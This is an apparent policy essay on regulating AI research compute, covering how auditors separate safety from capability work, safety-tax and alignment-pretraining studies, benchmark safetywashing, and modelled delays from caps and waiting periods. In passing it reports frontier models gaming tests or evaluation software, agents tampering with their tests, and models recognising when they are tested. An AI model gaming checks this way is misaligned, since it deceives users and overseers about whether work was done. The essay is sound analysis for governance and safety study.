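Under a cap, a floor or a levy, somebody has to decide which work counts as capability research. Some safety work makes models less capable, but some of the most valuable improvements in AI products began as safety research, so a rule can't classify work only by whether it improves a model.

### What safety training costs a model

Since late 2024, developers have concentrated on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that these models are often at least as easy to misuse as earlier ones. Developers therefore add safety training afterwards, which can be expensive.

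In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and measured how this affected their reasoning. When the training examples showed the model refusing almost at once, one model's rate of harmful answers fell from about 60 percent to under 1 percent, but its accuracy on reasoning problems fell by about 31 percentage points. When the examples showed the model thinking about each request first, accuracy fell by only about 7 points, but the rate of harmful answers was still about 31 percent. A plausible explanation is that the quick refusals taught the model to think less about everything.

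Later researchers reduced the tax a good deal. In 2025, the STAR-1 paper reported that training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples improved safety scores by 40 percent on average and reduced reasoning ability by about 1 percent. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found the same year that restricting safety training to a small adjustment of the model's weights preserved its reasoning. Lin and colleagues had already found in 2023 that averaging a model's weights from before and after training on human feedback recovered much of the ability lost in that training.

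Work that lowers the safety tax is hard to classify. Suppose a model scores 70 on reasoning tests before safety training, 39 after a crude version of that training and 69 after a better version. The better version lowers the original model's score by 1 point, so the research behind it looks like pure safety work. But the company can't responsibly sell the original model. Its alternative is the model that scores 39, and compared with that, the better version gains 30 points. An auditor measuring the capability gain has to choose one of these baselines, and the result depends almost entirely on that choice.

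In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to make models safer from the start of training. They trained fairly small models on about 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. For one model, they added invented articles, papers and stories in which AIs behave well when the stakes are high, amounting to about 1 percent of the training data. They then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as making a successor loyal to the model itself.

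| Test | Ordinary model | Model with the added documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that the documents covered | 45% misaligned | 9% misaligned |
| Scenarios that the documents did not cover | 40% | 6% |
| Covered scenarios, after later training and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest | 34% | 9% |

The model with the added documents lost at most 4 percentage points on average across seven capability tests. Tice and colleagues consider this loss minimal, though it might matter to a company in a close race. They also found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of this training gave most of the benefit, so a company could use the method on an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

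The results on scenarios outside the added documents are the most encouraging, since they suggest that the model learned more than a list of right answers. But the ordinary model's 45 percent is close to chance, so it's hard to say how strong its bad tendencies were to begin with. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can change a safety score a great deal while capability stays about the same or falls slightly, so at least some safety work can be separated from capability work.

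### When safety research makes models better

Training on human feedback is the best-known case of safety research spilling over into capability. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including members of their safety teams, trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They wanted a way to convey goals that nobody could write down exactly. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a language model trained this way over answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT later that year.

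The added training also took little compute. For the largest model, it took less than 2 percent of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

It is debatable how much this work advanced AI capabilities. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, argued in 2023 that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. If so, companies would soon have had useful chatbots anyway, and the spillover was smaller than ChatGPT's success suggests. Measuring the spillover properly would require knowing what companies would have done without the safety research.

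In 2023, researchers at OpenAI found another case in which the safer method was also the more capable one. Lightman and colleagues trained a model to judge every step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. Part of the appeal was that this rewards reasoning that people endorse. When the step-by-step judge chose among many attempted solutions, it picked a correct one for 78 percent of the test problems, compared with 72 percent for a judge of final answers.

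This advantage didn't last. According to Wang and colleagues, models that judge answers were crucial to building reasoning models until the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. R1 did very well with simple automatic checks of whether the final answer was right, and other developers adopted that approach. An auditor might reasonably have counted step-by-step judging as capability research in 2023 and as safety research two years later.

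Recent work on cheating raises the same difficulty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites cases collected by METR in which frontier models exploited visible tests or the evaluation software instead of doing the task. A coding agent that does this deceives its user and delivers a program that doesn't work. Research that stops the cheating makes the agent both safer and more useful, and I don't see how to separate the two benefits.

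Safety research sometimes produces tools and methods that are useful for capability work even when its results aren't. Tice and colleagues used other language models to write almost 15 million documents, and learned when in training to add them. A company could use the same software to write documents about chemistry, and the lessons about timing might help there too.

Nobody has measured the total spillover from safety research. To model its August minimums, the AI Futures Project assumed that devoting 25 percent of compute to published safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent to capability research. Per unit of compute, safety research would then advance capabilities a fifth as much as capability research. Gan also finds that spillover affects when to commit compute to safety, since committing early has little downside unless the safety work advances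 capability.

The earlier example of a company with 100 units of compute shows how wrong the assumption could be before the August minimums stopped working. Without a rule, the company used 70 units for capability research. Under the minimums it may use 5, and it must spend 25 on safety:

| Value of a unit of safety compute for capability | Effective capability compute |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
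| A fifth of a unit of capability compute | 10 |
| Two fifths | 15 |
| As much as a unit of capability compute | 30 |

Even in the last row, where the safety research is really capability research under another name, the company does less than half as much capability research as before, because customers receive 70 units however the auditors classify the rest. If there is a cap but no minimum for customers, a company that persuades auditors that 40 units of capability work are safety research can do 55 units of capability work under a cap of 15. Distinguishing safety work from capability work accurately is therefore much more important for a cap alone than for the August pair.

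### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Scores on safety tests can mislead a regulator that uses them to avoid judging projects itself, as *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed. The paper combined the results of dozens of models on standard capability tests into one capability score for each model, which captured about three quarters of the variation in the results. It then calculated how closely scores on each safety test followed that capability score.

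Models' scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked their general capability. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better truthfulness score and present it as safety progress. On other benchmarks, more capable models looked less safe, for example because they knew more about making weapons.

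The choice of measure can matter even when researchers are studying a single property. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Take two perfectly calibrated models, one always 90 percent confident and the other always 60 percent confident:

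- The more capable model scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.
- The less capable model scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

When two models are both perfectly calibrated, the more capable one can still get a much better Brier score. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated almost perfectly with capability, while a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy barely correlated with it. A company that could choose its own measure of calibration would have an obvious reason to choose the Brier score.

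Research since then suggests that benchmark scores that rose with capability in 2024 need not keep rising when developers find new ways to make models more capable. Several studies reviewed by Wang and colleagues, using TruthfulQA among other tests, found that reasoning models make up facts more often than other models. In 2026, after reviewing 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban still described the relationship between capability scores and safety robustness as "under-characterized". They recommend reporting capability, behaviour under attack and a company's disclosures separately, because a single safety score hides too much.

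A correlation across models also doesn't show what effect a particular project had. Taller children tend to read better because they tend to be older, but teaching a child to read doesn't make the child taller. Similarly, work that doesn't affect capability can improve a safety score that usually rises with capability.

An auditor could allow for the usual relationship between capability and safety scores. Suppose that among existing models, 10 extra points of capability usually come with 6 extra points on a safety test. A project then raises a model's capability by 5 points and its safety score by 9. Capability alone would predict a rise of 3, so the other 6 points are decent evidence that the project improved safety, even though it also raised capability.

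Whether the project should count as safety research depends on the purpose of the rule. A safety floor exists to get safety research done, so the 6 points are a good reason to count the project towards it. The 5 points are a good reason to also count the project against a capability cap, which exists to slow capability research. A government with both rules could count the project under both. It would then not need to determine the true purpose of mixed work, and a company couldn't escape the cap by pointing to a safety benefit.

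### A definition for a capability cap

Dean and Larsen define capability compute broadly and include mixed work, which fits this approach. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms or data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these.

Their wording is open to interpretation. They count work with "any" positive effect on capabilities, but exempt research with "minimal" effects and internal use of models without "significant" ones. A project with a small but real benefit for capabilities would count under the first wording but could be exempt under the others. Almost any study of a frontier model might teach its developers something useful, so a regulator would need to choose one of these standards.

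*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives two criteria for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even when companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the restriction. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to apply the definition, even when they disagree about whether a project really helps capabilities.

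The simplest definition that meets these standards counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield would still exempt "narrow" safety work, so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety, and "narrow" product development, so that outsiders keep access to the models. That access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. If experts couldn't agree on which work qualifies, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both exemptions. Dropping the safety exemption would make the cap easier to enforce, but a government that wanted more safety research would then probably also need to set a minimum for it.

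They would also rather count harmless work by mistake than exempt work that speeds up AI. They think it hardly matters how the definition treats activities that use very little compute. Training on human feedback is a difficult case for this view, because it used very little compute but made a large difference to the product. The view is still sensible, because it saves auditors' time and a cap on compute could not control ideas that need hardly any compute.

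Counting only large training runs would be a mistake, though. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that better methods would then accumulate unused. A rival could steal them in the meantime, and once the government allowed a large run, the company could apply them all at once and make a sudden jump in capability. Experiments on methods therefore have to count too, and they are much harder than large training runs to distinguish from safety experiments.

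Here is how Dean and Larsen's rule would probably treat five borderline projects:

| Project | Probable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: researchers examine a model's internal workings to find out whether it recognises tests | Exempt | The findings concern deception and would help little with training |
| Oversight of AI by AI: a company trains a critic model to find mistakes in another model's code | Capability | The company could use the critic's verdicts to train better programmers |
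| Tests of dangerous abilities: a company trains a copy of its model to hack, to learn the most it could do | Testing exempt, training disputed | The extra training makes a more capable model, at least for hacking |
| Alignment pretraining: a company adds documents about well-behaved AIs to its next large training run | Capability | The run produces a more capable model, whatever the documents do |
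| Preventing cheating: researchers stop a coding agent from tampering with its tests | Capability | The agent becomes more useful to customers and to the company's own researchers |

These answers depend on how the results are used. The interpretability project would become capability research if the team used its findings to choose better training data. The company could settle the dispute over the hacking model by deleting the copy after the tests and keeping its training data away from other teams. In that case, a rule about what the company may do with the result is easier to check than a rule about the purpose of the training.

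Three of the five projects count as capability work even though each has a serious safety purpose. These three tend to need more compute, since training models takes more chips than studying them. A cap that used this definition would therefore mostly restrict safety research that needs frontier-scale compute, but it would also prevent the company from disguising its next training run as that research.

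The number of projects whose classification matters may be fairly small. Each full training run in Tice and colleagues' experiment used about 20,000 hours of H100 chip time. A company with 100,000 such chips could finish a run in 12 minutes if it could divide the work perfectly. Whether an experiment of that size counts as safety or capability work hardly matters. The classification would matter a great deal if the company repeated the experiment on a frontier model, but there would be few projects that large, and auditors could spend weeks on each.

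### Four ways to draw the line

Dean and Larsen's rule classifies a project mainly by its effects. A regulator could instead classify it by why the company does the work, what method it uses or who benefits. Under any of these rules, a company has an incentive to relabel capability research as safety research. Lifland writes that a company can defeat almost any pacing rule in two basic ways, by misleading auditors about how it divides its compute or by hiding the compute. Dean and Larsen add that researchers can misclassify a project without deliberately lying, because those who want it to continue can persuade themselves that it is about safety.

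#### Intent

The most natural approach is to classify research by its intent, and companies already organise their teams this way. The critic model in the table would count as safety research if the company built it to supervise agents that people can no longer check. But a company could relabel such a project as safety research by moving it to the safety team and rewriting the proposal. Auditors could catch some crude cases by checking who asked for the work and which teams used the result.

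Even perfect knowledge of researchers' motives wouldn't be enough to separate safety work from capability work. The researchers who developed training on human feedback wanted to make AI safer, so an honest test of intent would have exempted their work, even though it also made models more capable. Intent can help show whether a company is being deceptive, but it is poor evidence of what the research will do.

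#### Method

A regulator could instead list techniques that count as safety research, such as reading a model's internal activity or testing whether it deceives people. Governments already define research in a similar way for statistical purposes. NCSES's *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation of official definitions, includes the OECD's five criteria, which require the work to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. An official can apply these criteria without asking what the company hopes to gain.

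The OECD criteria could help auditors separate research from routine operations, such as running a misuse monitor that has worked the same way for months. But the criteria can't separate safety research from capability research, because a good project of either kind meets all five. A list of approved safety techniques would help more, but companies could use a listed technique for an unapproved purpose, or claim credit for a much larger project that includes it. Suppose a training run takes 30 units of compute and 1 percent of its text consists of documents about well-behaved AIs. A company could call the whole run alignment pretraining and claim 30 units of safety research. An auditor should credit only the compute that the documents added, about 0.3 units.

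#### Who benefits

Another approach is to ask whether the benefits go to the public or stay with the company. The simplest version is to require publication, as the August proposal does. A company could get around this by publishing only what rivals can't use. For the critic model, it might release the code but withhold the million graded examples that made the critic good. It might also use the result for a year before publishing it. A regulator could require companies to promptly publish everything another laboratory would need to repeat the work, though this would weaken security somewhat.

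A project can benefit everyone without being safety research. If a company publishes a much cheaper way to train models, everyone benefits, but everyone can also build dangerous models sooner.

#### Measured capability gain

For a cap, the most relevant fact about a project is how much it improves the company's models. Auditors would have to estimate this gain under the AI Futures Project's alternative to publication, which keeps safety work private. They could ask the company to train two small models, one with the project's results and one without, and compare their scores. For the critic, they would compare a programmer model trained on its verdicts with one trained in the ordinary way.

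This approach depends least on how the company describes the work, but the measurement is difficult. Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Many benchmarks are also poor at distinguishing strong models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which the top models' scores were very close together on 29. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A regulator could easily miss real progress if it ignored gains below 1 point, but would often be counting noise if it included every gain.

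A company could also split its work to stay under the threshold. If the regulator ignores gains below 1 point, ten projects that each add half a point could add 5 points in total without any of them counting. Auditors would have to test related projects together. Nobody knows the gain until the company has already used the compute, but the regulator could correct for this later. If a project used 4 units of compute as safety research and turned out to be a major capability advance, the regulator could subtract 4 units from the company's next capability allowance. This might make companies reluctant to look for capability benefits in their safety work, which would be welcome under a cap.

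IFP's threshold for particular research activities would avoid much of this, because officials would only have to specify which activities must stop. But a government that funded safety work with the freed resources, or gave credit for it, would still have to decide what counts as safety work.

### How much relabelling to expect

Tax policy gives some idea of how companies behave when a label is worth money. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a Chinese programme that cut the tax rate of firms whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. Firms reported much more research once they had a reason to reach the threshold. The economists estimated that about 24 percent of the research spending reported was other spending relabelled as research.

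AI companies may relabel more than that, because safety is harder to distinguish from capability than research is from administration, and because a company that expects the next model to decide the race has more at stake than a tax bill. But a regulator would have only a handful of companies to watch and could keep auditors inside each one, though the auditors would need to be able to match chip records to projects.

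If a quarter of the work under a 25 percent safety floor were mislabelled, the company in the earlier example would still do about 19 units of safety research, up from 5. That is disappointing, but much better than having no floor. A company under a floor also has no reason to relabel more work than it needs to reach the minimum, whereas a levy encourages it to relabel every unit of capability compute, because each one saves it money. In simulations, Chen and colleagues similarly found that a threshold encouraged research more effectively than a tax credit when relabelling was common.

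## How much progress redirection would cost

Even if auditors classified every project correctly, a cap would limit only the compute a company may use for capability research, and wouldn't determine how much later more capable AI would arrive. A company that loses two thirds of its research compute would probably lose less than two thirds of its progress, because it would drop its least promising experiments first and design the others more carefully.

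### How a cut in compute becomes a delay

Gan describes the pace of AI progress with one equation:

pace = research productivity of the current model × (capability share × total compute)^ε

Research productivity rises as models improve, because more capable models do research faster. The exponent ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to research compute, so a 1 percent cut in compute slows progress by about ε percent. Halving compute would halve the pace if ε were 1 and have no effect if ε were 0. Gan uses 0.5, which means a company needs four times the compute to progress twice as fast.

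In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of its compute, which leaves that research with about 30 percent of the compute it had. If ε is 0.5, the company keeps 0.30^0.5, or about 55 percent, of its pace of progress. It keeps 70 percent if ε is 0.3 and 38 percent if ε is 0.8.

To convert pace into months, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's example of a company that, at full speed, takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. At 55 percent of that pace, it would take the company almost 33 months if nothing else changed. But the company keeps installing chips, and Gan assumes that its total compute doubles every six months, so the 20 percent it may use for capability research soon amounts to much more compute. The table applies Gan's formula to the cut from 66 to 20 percent.

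| ε | Pace just after the cut | Delay if total compute stays constant | Delay if total compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 7.8 months | 5.3 months |
| 0.5 | 55% | 14.7 months | 7.3 months |
| 0.8 | 38% | 28.8 months | 9.0 months |

Growth in compute shortens the delay and makes it less sensitive to ε. If progress responds strongly to compute, the cut slows progress more, but each new chip also speeds it up more.

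The delay from a cap also has an upper limit. With compute doubling every six months, 20 percent of the company's chips today provides as much compute as 66 percent did 10.3 months ago. A company capped at 20 percent therefore can't fall more than 10.3 months behind its uncapped schedule, whatever ε is. For a 15 percent cap, the limit is 12.8 months. To delay the company longer, a government would have to keep lowering the percentage or slow the growth of compute.

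Slowing the growth of compute, by contrast, would put a company further behind each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. A company would then be a year behind after two years and two years behind after four. This result depends on the assumption, which many people dispute, that AI can't set off an intelligence explosion by improving software alone.

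Self-improving research also shortens the delay. In Gan's scenario, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the beginning. Without that improvement, a company at full speed would need about 30 months to make the same progress, and the cut would delay it by 8.9 months instead of 7.3.

### Whether chips or researchers limit AI research

Nobody has measured ε directly. The closest evidence concerns whether researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of chips. ε is low if they can, and closer to 1 if every good idea needs a large experiment to test it.

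Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research effort between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024, a period in which compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, the two inputs can probably replace each other. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they can do so. It is 0 when the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and above 1 when one can readily replace the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58.

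Whitfill and Wu then counted the near-frontier experiments that a company could afford, instead of its raw compute, because frontier models have grown so much that an experiment close to their size costs far more than it used to. With this measure, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

The effect of a cap depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers. Suppose the two contribute equally at first, and a company then keeps all its researchers but only 30 percent of its chips. Its research would continue at 61 percent of its earlier pace if the elasticity is 2.58, and at 30 percent if it is 0.

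Both estimates are weakly supported. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant over the whole decade. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

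Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives reasons to think that chips limit AI progress less than economists' estimates for other industries suggest. One estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same were true of AI research, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold without more chips. Davidson finds such a low limit implausible because better researchers could learn more from small experiments, stop failing ones early and come up with better ideas. The manufacturing estimates cover the effect of adding more workers, not smarter ones.

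Davidson also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Companies hired many more researchers in that time, but extra researchers couldn't have helped if near-frontier experiments were the strict limit. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance of a very fast software explosion, meaning a gain within a year, on the same hardware, equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute.

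*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise calls the evidence on compute mixed. It cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill, based on limited data, that suggest progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated the research, because the growing AI workforce would outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

Most of this debate is about what would happen if AI researchers became abundant while the number of chips stayed the same. A broad cap would reduce both. AI researchers run on chips, and Dean and Larsen count that use as capability compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Here is what that model implies when research compute falls to 30 percent:

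| Who does the research | Pace left |
|---|---|
| People only | 58% |
| Half people, half AI | 46% |
| AI only | 30% |

A cut in compute should therefore reduce progress more as AI takes over the research. The last row probably overstates the effect, because a hundred AI researchers working in parallel don't achieve a hundred times as much as one, so losing some of them reduces progress less than their number suggests. A company could also limit the loss by moving its agents to smaller models that use less compute. I think an ε of 0.5 is reasonable for research that people still lead but too low for fully automated research. Gan's 18 months begin when AI has automated software engineering, so the 9.0 months in the earlier table may be more accurate than the 7.3.

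Recent experience at Anthropic could help settle this, but it is hard to interpret. According to Tadepalli, METR attributes 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute as well. Allowing for that would reduce AI's share to less than half and strengthen the case for limiting research compute. METR notes that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from telling who is right.

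A single ε also treats all uses of compute alike. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute that companies use for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training, and notes that a shortage in any of the three could hold back progress. A capped company would move chips to whichever use was most short of compute, which is another reason to expect it to lose less progress than a fixed formula suggests.

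### Methods that work only at scale

Some methods are useful only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained older and newer kinds of language models at several sizes, including a transformer without the improvements made since 2017. The improvements that help equally at every size had little combined effect. The largest gains came from changes that help more as compute grows, above all the switch to the transformer.

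Methods that help more at larger scale could make a cap slow progress more, since a company with less compute gains less from them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the benefit grows steadily in between, cutting the larger run to 30 percent of its compute lowers the gain only modestly, from 4 to about 3.5. A cap may do more harm by making such methods harder to discover, because researchers can easily overlook a method that gives only a 1.1-fold gain in a small test.

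Davidson concludes that dependence on scale makes a software explosion only slightly less likely. AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

In Anthropic's latest statement, from December, the company's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This might seem to suggest that compute hardly matters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, highlights another part of the statement, that most of Anthropic's recent frontier models took no more than 10^26 operations to train, including the later stages of training. A commenter on the post thinks the company's largest models may have used more.

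A run of 10^26 operations is small for a leading company. At the speed MIRI's draft treaty gives for H100 chips, 500,000 of them could finish it in a little over two days if they divided the work perfectly. A company under a 15 or 20 percent cap could therefore still do such a run, and would mostly lose experiments and AI researchers, which produce better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The statement is therefore a strong argument against limiting only the size of training runs, but a much weaker one against limiting research compute.

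### Estimates for particular policies

The AI Futures Project has published the most specific estimates of delay. Dean and Larsen estimated the delay from a compute cap, and Lifland made the other estimates in response to Amodei's November essay.

| Policy | Estimated delay | Assumptions | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability compute | about a year to the intelligence explosion | starts in January 2027 | a rough estimate, in a proposal whose details they are "not very confident" about |
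| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to top-expert-dominating AI | starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model | medians of wide distributions |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones | the company keeps it up throughout the takeoff | medians |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | other research continues | median, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low |

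The one-year estimate for a 15 percent cap is plausible but somewhat high. Gan's formula, starting from a 66 percent share, gives 9.3 months if ε is 0.5 and 11.3 months if it is 0.8. The comparison is rough because Dean and Larsen's cap starts on a fixed date, while Gan counts from the arrival of the Automated Coder. A full year is most plausible if progress responds strongly to compute, or if companies add chips more slowly than Gan assumes.

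Lifland's estimates for waiting periods probably overstate what Amodei's version would achieve, because Lifland assumes a wait for every increment in capability, while Amodei would require one only for models with significantly greater capabilities. Gould and Bostock's estimate of about four months is similar, even though it concerns superintelligence, a later milestone.

A wait imposed on each new model can delay the last milestone by longer than the wait itself, because the delays accumulate. Researchers with older models take longer to build the next one, which is then held back too. By contrast, a six-week delay to one pretraining run happens once. Researchers keep improving their data and methods during the delay, so the run starts late but benefits from those improvements. They can also keep training their existing models.

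### Why caps slow AI early and waiting periods slow it late

A cap reduces research compute from the first day, whether people or AI systems are doing the research. The AI Futures Project concedes that most of the resulting delay comes early. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed takes 15.1 months to get halfway from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, and 2.9 months to go the rest of the way. With the cut from 66 to 20 percent and an ε of 0.5, the two halves take 21.8 and 3.5 months, so more than nine tenths of the extra time comes in the first half.

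A waiting period, by contrast, slows research more when models improve faster. On the dates in Gan's full-speed scenario, always having to use a model that is 2.5 months old would slow research by about 10 percent in the fifth month, by a third at the halfway point and by about 65 percent at the end. The later figures are too high, because the wait would slow progress and so narrow the gap between old and new models, but the slowdown would still grow over time.

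The AI Futures Project's own modelling gave the same result. A nine-month lag allowed faster progress than the project's minimums for customers and safety research did at lower levels of capability, and slower progress at higher levels.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. They also consider a freeze, under which companies may never use models above a fixed level of capability for AI research. They call the comparison close enough that political feasibility should decide between the two if only one can pass.

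Whether a cap or a waiting period would slow progress more depends partly on whose progress one counts. Customers would feel a cap sooner, because it delays the modest improvements of the next year. A waiting period would affect them little at first, but it would slow research most when AI could improve fastest.

### What happens when a limit ends

If a company may not use some of its chips for capability research but can switch them back later, its progress may temporarily be faster than it would have been without the limit. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this requires that the limit end suddenly or that companies evade it, and also that progress be able to largely catch up with where it would have been.

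Gan's equation gives a rough estimate of this rebound. The table assumes that a company starts at the Automated Coder, compute doubles every six months and ε is 0.5. Each limit lasts 12 months, and then the company returns to its old share.

| Limit | Months behind when the limit ends | Months behind at top-expert-dominating AI | Length of the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.9 months |
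| Capability share cut from 66% to 20% | 4.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 months |
| Complete halt to capability research | 12 | 5.2 | 2.1 months |

After the pause, the company makes in about 11 months the progress that would otherwise have taken 18, because its compute quadrupled in the meantime. A year's pause therefore delays the last milestone by only about five months. It also shortens the most dangerous period, leaving less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

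The true rebound could be larger. During a pause, companies could generate training data for later use, and engineers would continue to make models cheaper to run, as the AI Futures Project notes. Methods that help only at large scale might also become useful all at once when a company's largest runs suddenly grew.

It could be smaller if the limit discouraged companies from buying chips. Gan assumes it wouldn't, which is reasonable for a year or so, given that Anthropic makes most of its purchases under multi-year commitments. Over a longer period, chip purchases would depend on how much customers would pay for the freed compute. If they paid well, companies would have good reason to keep buying, and the stock of chips available for a later race would grow.

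A government can prevent much of the rebound by lifting the limit gradually. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that if a company's compute quadruples during a one-year delay, the company can then follow its original path exactly, using one eighth of its compute instead of half. So if a government followed a one-year halt with a cap of 12.5 percent of compute, every later milestone would arrive 12 months late. The dangerous period would last as long as it would without the halt, and the rest of the compute would be available for safety research and customers. This works only if the government can keep the cap in place after the halt, when companies would be most eager to make up for lost time.

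### Which inputs people have measured

Most of the numbers behind these delays are judgements. Under Gan's assumptions, the cut from 66 to 20 percent causes a delay of 7.3 months. The table shows how that delay changes when one input is varied at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Where it comes from | Delay with another value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.5 | Gan's assumption | 5.3 months at 0.3; 9.0 at 0.8 |
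| Growth of total compute | doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption, which matches one company's spending | 9.9 months if it doubles every 12 months |
| Time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement | 5.0 months if it is 9 months; 9.3 if it is 36 |
| Capability share before the cap | 66% | Dean and Larsen's illustration | 5.5 months if it is 50% |
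| Speed-up of research from better models | tenfold | Gan's assumption | no change if the takeoff still lasts 18 months |

The estimate of compute growth has the strongest evidence. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, equivalent to doubling every six months. Gan still treats this as a fast case, because Anthropic was growing faster than most of its rivals and spending isn't the same as physical compute. Companies could report the capability share accurately if they kept suitable accounts, and Anthropic's one-week snapshot is a start.

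Any estimate of the takeoff's length is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, and accounting can't improve it much. But ε could be measured better now. A company could choose some of its research teams at random, give them half their usual compute for three months, and compare their results with the other teams' results. This would probably understate ε for the whole company, since the teams with less compute could borrow ideas from the rest.

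Estimating the cost of redirection would also require a measure of progress. Kaplan has published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and OpenAI released its own record in November. Loss is useful for comparing training methods, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a team could make a major advance there without changing the loss. Davidson has asked companies to publish data on how much their new algorithms help at different scales. That data would also show how much a capped company loses when it can run only smaller experiments.

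## How much risk the redirected research would remove, and who should pay

Delaying more capable AI by seven months or a year makes sense only if the extra safety research substantially reduces the danger. The delay may also be unnecessary, because a company could take the compute from serving customers instead of from capability research. Gan, whose pace equation underlies many of the delay estimates, built a model to compare these two sources of compute.

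The model's risk figures are assumptions based on judgements in a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how likely a catastrophe is or how much safety research lowers the chance. Gan works out what a regulator should do if those judgements are right.

### How the model works

Gan follows one company through the 18 months in that example between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. In the example, there is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. At full speed, the company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

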